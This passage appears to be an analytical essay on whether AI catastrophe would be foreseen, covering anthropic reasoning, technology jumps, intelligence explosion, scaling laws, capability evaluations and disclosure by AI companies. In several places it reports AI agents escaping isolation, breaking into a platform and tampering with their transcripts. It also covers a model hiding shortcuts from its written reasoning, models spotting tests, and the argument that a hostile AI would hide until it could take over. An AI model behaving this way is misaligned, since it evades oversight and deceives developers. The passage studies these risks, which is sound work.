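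Nielsen calls the opposite view the "friendly world hypothesis": people are extremely unlikely ever to acquire capabilities that make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even with today's weak policing and global governance. There is a range of positions between this and Bostrom's hypothesis, so one isn't the exact negation of the other. Nielsen believed in a friendly world for most of his life, and thinks many technologists still assume it without argument.

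Sceptics understandably want a specific example of a black ball. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, says this is hard to provide, partly because anyone who found a cheap and simple recipe for catastrophe would be wise not to publish it. That is true, but it leaves sceptics with very little to check.

### Does survival show that the world is safe?

The fact that nothing has destroyed the world yet is less reassuring than people often think, because only survivors can look at the record. The same problem came up with particle colliders. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that this selection effect makes people underestimate the risk of natural catastrophes.

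In one of their examples, a supervolcano has a 50% chance of erupting in a given million years, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving the eruption. Of 200 planets like ours, 100 have an eruption. People survive on 10 of those, and on all 100 planets without one. Geologists will therefore find traces of an eruption on only 10 of the 110 inhabited planets, or one in eleven, although the true chance was one in two, which is 5.5 times as high. The deadlier the eruption, the larger this ratio becomes. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that history should give us no confidence at all about events that would certainly kill everyone. They are mainly concerned with hazards such as asteroids, supervolcanoes and exploding stars, for which the estimates rely heavily on traces found on Earth.

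Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the arithmetic but not the conclusion, because the conclusion ignores that survival is evidence of low risk. Suppose geologists examine eleven such periods, find one eruption, and want to know whether the chance of an eruption in each period is one in two or one in eleven.

- Surviving all eleven periods is about 280 times as likely if the chance is one in eleven.
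- Among survivors, finding exactly one eruption is about 4 times as likely if the chance is one in two. This is the effect that Ćirković and colleagues describe.

Together, these favour the lower chance by about 70 to 1. The geologists would get the same answer if the eruptions had never threatened anyone.

Thomas also imagines Jill, who lives on Mars and studies the earth's volcanoes. Nobody would object if she used the earth's record to estimate how often they erupt. Jack, who lives on earth, knows the same geology. He would not exist if an eruption had killed everyone, but Thomas sees no reason why this should change what the evidence supports.

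Thomas expects some disagreement, because philosophers dispute how to reason from the fact of one's own existence. But *Against Anthropic Shadow*, a post on the EA Forum, reaches a similar result for different reasons. It argues that the effect depends on a very specific choice of reference class (the group of observers from which you imagine yourself to be randomly drawn) and disappears under another standard approach.

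If Thomas is right, Tegmark and Bostrom were also too cautious when they used the earth's age to estimate the risk of cosmic disasters. At 95% confidence, their method puts the typical interval between such disasters at 2.5 billion years or more. Thomas calculates that simply counting the years without a disaster gives an interval of at least 4.5 billion years.

Thomas seems to have the better of this argument, but a clean record is still weak evidence about new technology, for the simpler reason that the record is short. Suppose, generously, that humanity has already made 100 inventions powerful enough that they could have been black balls. If each had a 1% chance of being one, the chance of avoiding a black ball every time would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Our survival is therefore compatible with a 1% risk from each new invention of this kind, and future inventions may be more powerful than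 past ones.

Scientists can sometimes learn about disasters they have never seen by studying smaller ones. Ćirković and colleagues suggest extrapolating from small craters to large ones, which works if impacts of all sizes follow a smooth pattern. But accidents caused by a technology sometimes go from small to very large with none in between.

### How often does technology jump?

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) looked for sudden jumps in the history of technology. The researchers measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. For example, suppose a record stands at 600 units and has been rising by two units a year. If it reaches 800 five years later, it has made 100 years of progress in five, so the jump is 95 years. The researchers called a jump large if it was at least 100 years, and robust if they judged that it clearly broke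 with the earlier trend.

Of the 38 trends the researchers examined, 20 had a jump of more than ten years' worth of progress, 15 had a large one, and 12 had one that was both large and robust. Ten events produced all the large, robust jumps. The researchers had deliberately picked trends that seemed likely to jump, so 12 out of 38, or 32%, is a loose upper limit for technology in general.

Large jumps occurred in 11 of 16 trends in single features of products, such as the size of ships, but in none of the six trends that measured how well a product did its main job. Six trends is a small sample, but it suggests that one feature of a technology can improve suddenly while its overall usefulness improves more steadily. For instance, the ratings of the best chess programs never jumped by more than ten years' worth of progress between 1984 and 2018.

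Nuclear weapons were among the largest technological jumps. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* puts the increase in explosive power per kilogram at about 7,000 years of earlier progress. *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (Grace, 2015) reports that in 1940 nobody had made an explosive twice as powerful as TNT, but by 1945 the best was 4,500 times as powerful. *What's up with nuclear weapons?* (Grace, 2015) suggests that there were no intermediate steps because none exist in nature. The weakest nuclear energy source holds roughly a thousand times as much energy per kilogram as the strongest chemical one.

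Atomic bombs did not clearly cause a sudden change in the cost of an explosion. AI Impacts estimates that early atomic bombs cost about $17,000 per ton of TNT equivalent to make, in 2014 dollars, while TNT had cost roughly $10,000 a ton in 1920. In *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano adds that the wartime bombs were cost-competitive with firebombing even with the Manhattan Project included, and that by 1950 atomic bombs were about ten times cheaper than firebombing.

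A military accountant could therefore call the change gradual, but the damage a single device could do, which is the relevant measure for accidents, increased almost overnight. The first fatal accident with a bomb core happened at Los Alamos on 21 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima. Experience with older explosives was not much help either. Nielsen quotes Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry and knew the navy's weapons well: "The bomb will never go off, and I speak as an expert in explosives."

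### Would dangerous AI fail visibly first?

Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares doubt that a smaller AI catastrophe will come before a world-ending one. They are worried about superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work. In *Will there be warning shots?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, they write that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence does not destroy a tenth of the planet, just as primates a tenth of the way to being hominids did not travel a tenth of the distance to the moon.

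Grace points out that when Yudkowsky compares AI to nuclear technology, he means a pile of uranium going critical, not the jump in the power of weapons. Near the critical threshold, a tiny change in the pile makes the difference between a reaction that dies out and runaway growth. If each fission causes 0.99 further fissions on average, a chain that starts with one fission produces about 100 in total and then stops. If each causes 1.01, the thousandth generation alone contains about 21,000.

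People can have a warning sign without an accident. While building the first nuclear reactor in 1942, Fermi's team measured the neutrons as they added each layer, and predicted when the reaction would sustain itself. They could do this because they had a good theory and knew what to measure. AI researchers have no comparable theory of when a model becomes able to take over.

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that a capable hostile system would not reveal itself early. A failed attempt to escape or seize power would probably lead its developers to shut it down or retrain it, so a system with good judgement would wait until it was likely to succeed. They think a less capable AI might cause a visible disaster, but they expect people to draw the wrong lesson from it. If a terrorist used AI to make a pathogen, for example, AI companies might conclude that the world urgently needed better AI to defend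 against pandemics.

They also doubt that developers could learn enough from such an accident. After the Apollo 1 fire killed three astronauts in 1967, engineers were able to trace the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaky coolant line because they understood every part of the spacecraft. AI developers, they say, usually just retrain a misbehaving model until the behaviour becomes rare.

Christiano expects more gradual progress. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he argued that before anyone builds an extremely powerful AI, people will have built and widely used slightly worse ones. He predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. If so, weaker systems would be doing important work, and some would fail visibly, before any AI could take over. But harm may not rise as gradually as ability. In *What failure looks like* (2019),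 Christiano warned that if people are good at fixing small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes a cybersecurity test in which OpenAI gave tasks to about 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to work in isolation. The agents coordinated on a makeshift message board, gained internet access without permission, broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and tried to tamper with their own transcripts. Christiano's view predicts clumsy, visible failures like this. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that more skilful agents might have altered the transcripts successfully. The incident counts against the idea that every dangerous system will hide until it can win, but it does not show that the most capable ones will fail so openly.

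### How AI research could shorten the interval

Even if smaller accidents come first, they help only if people have enough time to respond before the large one. Chan and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, consider what would happen if AI took over improving AI. Better systems would do more research, and do it faster, which would produce still better systems.

Whether this feedback loop speeds up depends on a number called *r*, which compares how much research labour each improvement adds with how much harder the next improvement is to find. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and fades if it is below 1, much as in the uranium pile. Central estimates from three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9, but they are very uncertain, and in two of those areas the plausible range extends below 1.

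Chan and colleagues assume that software improvements now double the efficiency of AI training about every 4.5 months. If AI did all the research, then under the average estimates each doubling would take 76% as long as the one before. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as today, and the progress that now takes a year would take about five weeks.

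Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first serious accident comes from a model two years of progress short of one that could cause a catastrophe, at today's pace. A new law takes 18 months to pass and apply. The same model of accelerating progress then gives roughly these results:

| State of AI research when the accident happens | Time until a catastrophe is possible | Result |
|---|---|---|
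| Progress continues at today's pace | 24 months | Law in force with 6 months to spare |
| AI has just taken over all the research | 14 months | Law 4 months late |
| Progress is already ten times as fast | 10 weeks at most | Law more than 15 months late |

Some defences would speed up too, since AI could help to find and fix software flaws, but others depend on physical work. Chan and colleagues point out that AI might help to design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to each patient.

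They acknowledge that their calculation leaves out possible shortages of computing power and data. They think AI has not yet reached the point where the loop would sustain itself, but is probably getting close. AI might also become superhuman in a few fields, such as mathematics, long before it does in general, which would give people more time to respond. Training a frontier model can take three months or more, which could set a minimum interval between generations. But companies can keep improving a model after its main training run, and nobody has direct evidence of how much the long runs would slow progress.

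## Can AI companies predict what their next model will be able to do?

If AI starts to speed up AI research, a first serious accident may leave too little time to pass a law. It would then help a great deal to know what a model can do before its developer trains it, or at least before anyone uses it. AI companies are quite good at forecasting a future model's average error at predicting text, but that number is a poor guide to the model's specific abilities.

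### What scaling laws predict

A language model starts by learning to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous collection of text. Developers call this stage pretraining. To measure progress, they show the model text it has not seen before and record the probability *p* that it gave to each token that actually came next. The loss, or log-perplexity, is

loss = average of −ln *p*

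A model that was always certain and always right would have a loss of 0.

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues trained models of many sizes and found that loss falls along a smooth curve as computing power, data and model size grow together. For computing power *C*, the curve was roughly

loss ∝ *C*^(−0.05)

Each tenfold increase in computing power cuts the loss by about 11%. A company can train a few small, cheap models, fit a curve to their losses and estimate a large model's loss before paying to train it. According to OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023), the company predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power.

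The curve applies to one method of training, and methods improve. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Only the developer knows which improvements it is about to use, so outsiders have to guess.

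### Why loss does not determine abilities

Loss is an average over all tokens, and few of them relate to any particular danger. Suppose one token in a thousand depends on getting a sum right, and a new model gives the right digit a probability of 90% where the old one gave it 10%. The new model can do arithmetic that the old one couldn't, but the average loss has fallen by only ln 9 ÷ 1,000, or about 0.002. Slightly better comma placement could reduce the loss by the same amount.

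In November 2026 OpenAI released its own models' losses on its internal code. Companies rarely publish such figures. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the accompanying essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, matches several levels of loss to the abilities that appeared at each. The middle column below converts each loss to a typical probability for the correct token, assuming natural logarithms.

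| Loss | Typical probability of the right token | Ability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| 0.76 | 47% | Solving major open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68–0.70 | about 50% | Unknown |

Nobody could have worked out the last column from the other two. Pachocki says it was "not at all clear a priori" that these abilities would appear at these levels. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, one of Zvi Mowshowitz's detailed posts on new models, reports Yudkowsky's comment that nobody on earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which levels. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" in the bottom row, but doesn't know what they will be and says OpenAI may not be testing for them.

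That is unusually direct support for the claim that AI developers may not know what their models can do. It is also a public warning that an insider gave in advance. Pachocki has a rough idea of the loss at which something important will happen, but not of what it will be.

After pretraining, developers also use reinforcement learning, which teaches a model to solve problems and write code by rewarding successful answers. Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, responded to Pachocki in December. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) says that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining but does not reflect this second stage. The omission matters a lot because models with similar loss can differ in capability. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining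 loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Over the same period, the length of the programming tasks that OpenAI's models could complete grew about ninetyfold, from about 4 minutes of a human programmer's time to about 6 hours, on METR's estimates in Lee (2026), *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*. Someone tracking only the loss would not have seen this increase.

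### The dispute over "emergent abilities"

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. For example, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) scored close to zero on a set of short arithmetic problems, but the version with 13 billion did much better.

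Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied with *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). They blamed most of the jumps on the scoring. More than 92% of the emergent abilities in one large collection of tests showed up under just two scoring rules, both of which gave no credit for a nearly correct answer. If a model gets each token right with probability *p*, it gets a ten-token answer completely right with probability *p*¹⁰:

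| Chance of getting each token right | 50% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of getting all ten right | 0.1% | 3% | 11% | 35% | 60% | 90% |

A model's score with partial credit can rise steadily while its score for fully correct answers stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 partial credit for sums that were nearly right, its arithmetic score improved smoothly with model size.

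They were probably right about many of the jumps on Wei's list, but the all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters for safety, because a cyberattack with ten necessary steps fails if any step fails. That score is hard to forecast even when the underlying trend is smooth. If a developer predicts a 90% success rate per step and could be wrong by five percentage points either way, the chance of completing all ten steps could be anywhere from 20% to 60%. Partial credit also helps only people who already know which ability to measure.

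Users notice sudden jumps in ability too. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote that two models from November 2025 were only incrementally better than their predecessors, but had crossed an "invisible capability line" and could suddenly solve many much harder coding problems.

### Forecasting particular abilities and rare behaviour

Some forecasts of specific abilities have worked. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's success rate on a set of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power. But the "GPT-4 Technical Report" said that other abilities remained hard to predict. On one test of reasoning, performance had fallen as models got larger, until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

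In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Charlie Snell and colleagues looked slightly further ahead by giving small models extra training on examples of a task. This made the ability appear in smaller models than it otherwise would, and the more examples they used, the smaller the models could be. By extending this pattern back to no examples, they could sometimes predict whether a model trained with up to four times as much computing power would have the ability. The method can't predict an ability that nobody has thought of, because the developer has to choose the task and collect examples of it.

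A dangerous behaviour can also be too rare to show up in testing. If a model does something harmful once in a million answers, a test of 10,000 answers has only a 1% chance of catching it, but a product that gives a billion answers a day would do it a thousand times a day. Erik Jones and colleagues, in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), estimated the chance of a harmful answer to each of many test questions, including chances much too small to notice in ordinary use. The highest of these chances rises fairly regularly as the number of questions grows, so they could extrapolate to the far larger number that users would ask. Their forecasts worked for up to a thousand times as many questions as they had tested. The method can help a developer forecast how a model it already has will behave after release, provided that users ask similar questions to the testers, but it can't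 predict what the next model will do.

The best-known trend in AI abilities comes from METR, which estimates how long a programming task can be, in human working time, before a model fails half the time. METR reported in March 2025 that this length had been doubling about every seven months. At that rate, the 3 hours GPT-5 managed in August 2025 should have grown to about 5.4 hours by February 2026, but METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released that month.

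But Lee reports that the 12-hour estimate had a range of 5 to 66 hours. The range was so wide because Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest tasks in the test, and METR had too few harder ones to show where it would fail. The model could therefore have been anywhere from roughly on trend to twelve times above it. This uncertainty grows as models improve unless testers add harder tasks, which take longer to write and check.

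### Trends that broke in 2026

Even loss stopped following its earlier trend. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed 13 models in the OpenAI data for METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022, then by about 0.156 a year from February 2026, 7.1 times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.69, in the middle of the range where Pachocki expects new abilities, would take more than three years at the old rate and between five and six months at the new one.

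There may be an ordinary explanation. On LessWrong, gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining, then solved the problem and applied two years of saved-up research and spare computing power at once. OpenAI similarly credits mostly long-term research and investment in computing, and automation to a smaller extent, although AI helped design its most recent models. Toby Ord has worried that the shape of the curve is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it, which Mowshowitz thinks is possible but unlikely.

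If gw is right, people inside OpenAI had good reason to expect the acceleration, while outsiders had reason to expect a slowdown. In December 2024, Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* relayed news reports that all three leading labs were disappointed with their recent large training runs. A reader of those reports could not have used a scaling law to predict when one of the labs would fix the problem.

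Progress on broader measures of ability also sped up. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one score, and the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174, five points above the previous record and ahead of the earlier trend. Five points is about four months of progress at the old rate, so this was a much smaller surprise than the one in pretraining.

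METR found a larger change when it studied Anthropic from the inside for eleven weeks. stol.it's *KI macht sich selber besser* reports that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and that AI might account for 80% of the acceleration, though METR called that figure uncertain. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's own team had not expected much acceleration. The faster trend was also hard to see without data on unreleased models. Someone who looked only at public models could reasonably have concluded that progress had jumped once and then continued at its old speed.

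The sharpest break from past progress came in mathematics. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder found that 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems had been resolved in six months. The previous record for a whole year was four. OpenAI had been testing its models on open problems for more than a year, and the groundbreaking results began when it switched to the model with a loss of 0.76. The test was well chosen and detected the new ability quickly, but it gave no advance notice.

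In October OpenAI published solutions by one internal model, including solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems. Most came from a single prompt, according to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*. The model was given about 4,000 problems and solved at least 372, but Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) notes that the company did not say which ones it failed to solve. A list of failures would be very useful for forecasting, because it would show the model's limits and let people track how fast those limits move.

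Publicly available models already had some of this ability. In August, OpenAI announced ten results from an unreleased model. Users then got two released models, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, to prove one of those results, the existence of non-sofic groups (a long-standing question in algebra). Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* calls this an overhang because the main obstacle had often been that nobody had asked. Both companies had released a harmless mathematical ability without knowing it, and the process would have been the same for a dangerous ability.

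Other evidence shows AI doing worse than the trends suggest. Kelly Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two models at the top of Epoch's index. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from records of staff AI use at OpenAI and Google that the tasks AI completes successfully there are far shorter than benchmark trends imply, and that the gap is growing. Naam attributes part of the gap to benchmarks using tasks that can be scored automatically, which are tidier than most work.

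In an earlier comparison, Epoch AI saw no acceleration on a test that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, although progress on its other measures had sped up. It suggested that developers had not aimed their recent reinforcement learning at those conditions. A trend on one benchmark may therefore partly reflect what companies chose to train for, and those choices could change with the next model.

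### How the forecasters did

*When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, lists forecasts that turned out too slow. In 2021 the forecasting site Metaculus expected the first "truly general AI" in 2049. Its estimate moved to 2037 in 2022 and to 2033 in 2023. Superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests, put the chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%. AI reached that standard in July 2025.

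If forecasters can tell that their next revision will probably be towards an earlier date, they should make it now. A long run of revisions in one direction therefore suggests that they reacted too little to each surprise. But some revisions have gone the other way. *AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, described AI taking over AI research in 2027, and its authors later moved their dates back. By the autumn of 2026, even the author with the earliest forecast gave only a 50% chance that an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would arrive before 2029.

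Then they reversed course. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) reported unanimous agreement that such an AI would likely arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Its forecasts gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up one lab's research. That month, Nextgov/FCW's *'I was seriously wrong'* reported that the forecasting group Sentinel had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

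The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel also changed position, largely because of the results in mathematics. Earlier in 2026, Patel had thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

These people read the same news and often read each other, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached it separately. The researcher Ege Erdil saw the same events and still expects a longer wait. In a debate that Patel published on 27 November, Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation, and about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. The forecasts concern slightly different events, so they are only roughly comparable.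 But Erdil expects slower progress than the others, and even his one in five chance within about two years is high for a government that needs 18 months to pass a law.

### Capability evaluations as warning instruments

Since forecasts are this uncertain, developers also test each model once it exists. To turn a capability evaluation into a warning, they first describe how a model could contribute to a catastrophe, for example by helping a beginner make a known biological weapon. They then set a capability threshold, the level of tested ability at which they will require stronger safeguards. Next, testers try to get the model to perform as well as it can, because a poor result may only mean that they prompted it badly. Finally, someone has to decide whether the results show that the model has crossed the threshold.

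The threshold resembles the critical levels that Biggs and colleagues wanted ecologists to define in advance. But most dangerous abilities cannot be measured directly, as the concentration of a gas can, and evaluations cover only what somebody has thought to look for. Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* quotes Anthropic's statement that the model had become much better at controlling robots, even on tasks it had not been explicitly trained to do.

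Anthropic has a lower threshold for help with chemical and biological weapons that already exist in some form and a higher one for novel weapons. According to its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026), it already treated that model as having reached the lower threshold.

The most direct way to measure how much AI helps beginners is to give some of them an AI model and compare them with beginners who don't have one. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. The participants attempted tasks that resemble the steps of producing a virus. The core set of tasks was completed by 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet-only group, a difference that was not statistically significant.

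That is reassuring about those models, but only nine people completed the core tasks, too few for the trial to detect a moderate effect on that outcome. On the individual tasks, the AI group did better in four out of five. When the researchers pooled these results, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62 (more than a doubling). The trial took place in the summer of 2025, and its results came out the following February, when newer models were already on the market. A developer that releases a new model every few months cannot wait for a trial like this each time.

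For the higher threshold, Anthropic had relevant experts work on demanding research problems with Claude Mythos 5.2. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes the results from November 2026. In a scenario involving bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model, as did 14 of 16 in another involving rare-earth metals. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still tended to mistake small variations on existing work for new ideas.

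Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz agreed, but asked what result would have changed the company's mind. That is a good question because the estimated time saved nearly doubled from one model to the next, while the feasibility score stayed low. If Anthropic had said beforehand that it would act at, say, 20 days saved or a feasibility score of 5, outsiders could at least check whether it did.

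Mowshowitz also expects that someone will eventually find a way around the models' weaknesses, producing a sudden jump in ability, and doubts that this method will reveal it in advance. That seems right if "in advance" means before the model exists. Modest gains are a poor guide to when the remaining obstacle will disappear, for the same reason that a ten-step task can go from almost always failing to usually working. Tests of the finished model could still catch the change before release if the testers found the right way to use it. They would then have only until the first risky use to respond, and that may be by the company's own staff while testing continues.

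Numerical thresholds still require judgment. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI doubling the pace of the company's AI research and development. Mowshowitz quotes an estimate that the pace of progress at the time of Mythos 5.2 was 1.88 times the earlier rate, with a range from 1.62 to 2.28. When analysts refitted the data 100 times, 32 of the results were 2 or higher. Anthropic said in its system card that the model was below the threshold. A day after the release, it told investors in a filing that it had met the threshold, because the rule also counts acceleration the company expects from future models. Anthropic also admits in the filing that it has in the past noticed a significant acceleration only after it had happened.

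A threshold that includes expected progress suits fast-improving abilities better than one based only on measured abilities, because it can give people some time to prepare. But it depends on the company's willingness to announce an expectation that it could easily keep to itself.

### When the signs themselves mislead

Evaluations and monitoring rely on a model's visible behaviour reflecting what it would do elsewhere. But METR's *Notes* reports that recent models are increasingly able to distinguish alignment tests from capability tests, often because something about the situation looks fake.

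Developers can also damage the tools they use to monitor their models. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and reading it is one of the easiest ways to notice that a model is cheating on a task. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to this written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%. Counting only those would have made the problem look more than half solved, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

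The penalty had at least partly taught the model to leave shortcuts out of its written reasoning, and Google gives this as an example of why it does not normally penalise what a model writes there. Google found the problem by comparing what the model wrote with what it did, which is possible when a shortcut leaves traces in the finished work. This is much harder for a plan the model has not yet carried out, when the written reasoning may be the only warning sign.

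## If an AI company saw the danger, would the public learn of it?

A developer is the first to see its model's training losses, test results and any odd passages in the model's written reasoning. Outsiders learn of them only if someone inside the company shares them. The strongest version of the worry is that no lab will ever announce a world-ending device. Nobody can test this directly, because as far as anyone knows no lab has built one. But AI companies have found smaller dangers in their own models, and how they handled those is evidence of whether they would disclose a larger one.

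AI companies often issue general warnings. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, which said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement didn't mention a particular model or date, and signing it didn't commit anyone to change what they were doing. Admitting that a particular model is too dangerous to sell would cost a company much more, because it has already paid to train the model.

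### Reasons to keep quiet

The most obvious reason is money. A model that stays off the market earns little, and investors may start to doubt the next one too. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) described OpenAI and Anthropic trying to convince Wall Street that their businesses were sound while assuring governments that their models were not too risky. But selling shares also creates some pressure to be candid, since companies must tell investors about material risks. Anthropic admitted in a filing to investors that it had met its AI research threshold.

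Rivalry makes silence easier to justify. If a competitor will have the same ability in six months, a company that holds back alone seems to achieve little, and announcing the danger shows the competitor what to look for. In 1939, Joliot-Curie's neutron paper alerted several governments in much the same way.

A cautious company lawyer has a reason to discourage employees from writing memos that predict harm. If a model later hurts someone, such a memo is good evidence that the company could have foreseen it. Governments may also want secrecy, as they did with nuclear physics during the Second World War.

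Finally, describing a danger can help somebody create it, as opponents of publishing the mousepox result argued. This is often a good reason for silence, but a company can also use it to hide its other reasons. If a company says it withheld details for safety, the public cannot tell whether those details would have helped an attacker or embarrassed the company.

### Models in use before outsiders hear of them

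Internal deployment is a company's use of an AI model for its own work before or without public release. Engineers may use a new model to write code, run experiments and help train its successor before it is ready for customers. A company might also choose not to release its best research tool, to keep it from competitors. Charlotte Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, warned in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) that a company could automate its research this way and pull far ahead without anyone outside noticing.

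Deploying a model only inside the company prevents customers from misusing it. But the model can still be stolen, and a misaligned model may have access to the code and computers used to build the next one. The company also goes without the help of millions of users, who often notice strange behaviour before the developer does.

The delay before outsiders find out also matters more as research speeds up. Suppose a company uses each model privately for four months. At today's pace, the public is four months behind. If AI made research ten times as fast, the public would be behind by an amount of progress that now takes more than three years.

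### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not put its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, on general sale because it was too good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. This is the best counterexample to the claim that an AI company would stay silent about a danger it saw. In the announcement, which Willison quotes, the company said the model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic expected such abilities to spread before long, possibly to people less committed to using them safely, and wanted to give the software industry time to prepare.

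Anthropic also published a 244-page model card. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, the company had never before published one for a model it wasn't selling commercially.

Anthropic gave defenders access first. Its *Project Glasswing* lists launch partners including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got the model. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. It may not have fully chosen the timing, because Build Fast with AI's *Claude Mythos* (2026), a post on a vendor's blog, reports that the model had leaked by accident on 26 March. But a leak didn't oblige the company to hold the model back or to explain at such length why it was dangerous.

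The general restriction on models of this class lasted nine weeks. It ended on 9 June, when Anthropic launched Fable 5 for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*).

The British government's AI Security Institute tested the model, and its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. Two days after the June release, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and distinguished two skills that people arguing over whether the danger was real had tended to conflate.

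To measure exploitation, which means turning a known flaw into a working attack, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into an index. It estimated that Mythos Preview was around 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. The evidence on finding flaws in the first place was less clear. Reports of serious vulnerabilities at 21 organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, but Project Glasswing had also paid for a lot of extra searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. When the maintainers of curl, a heavily audited piece of software, tried Mythos Preview, it found one minor vulnerability and raised four false positives.

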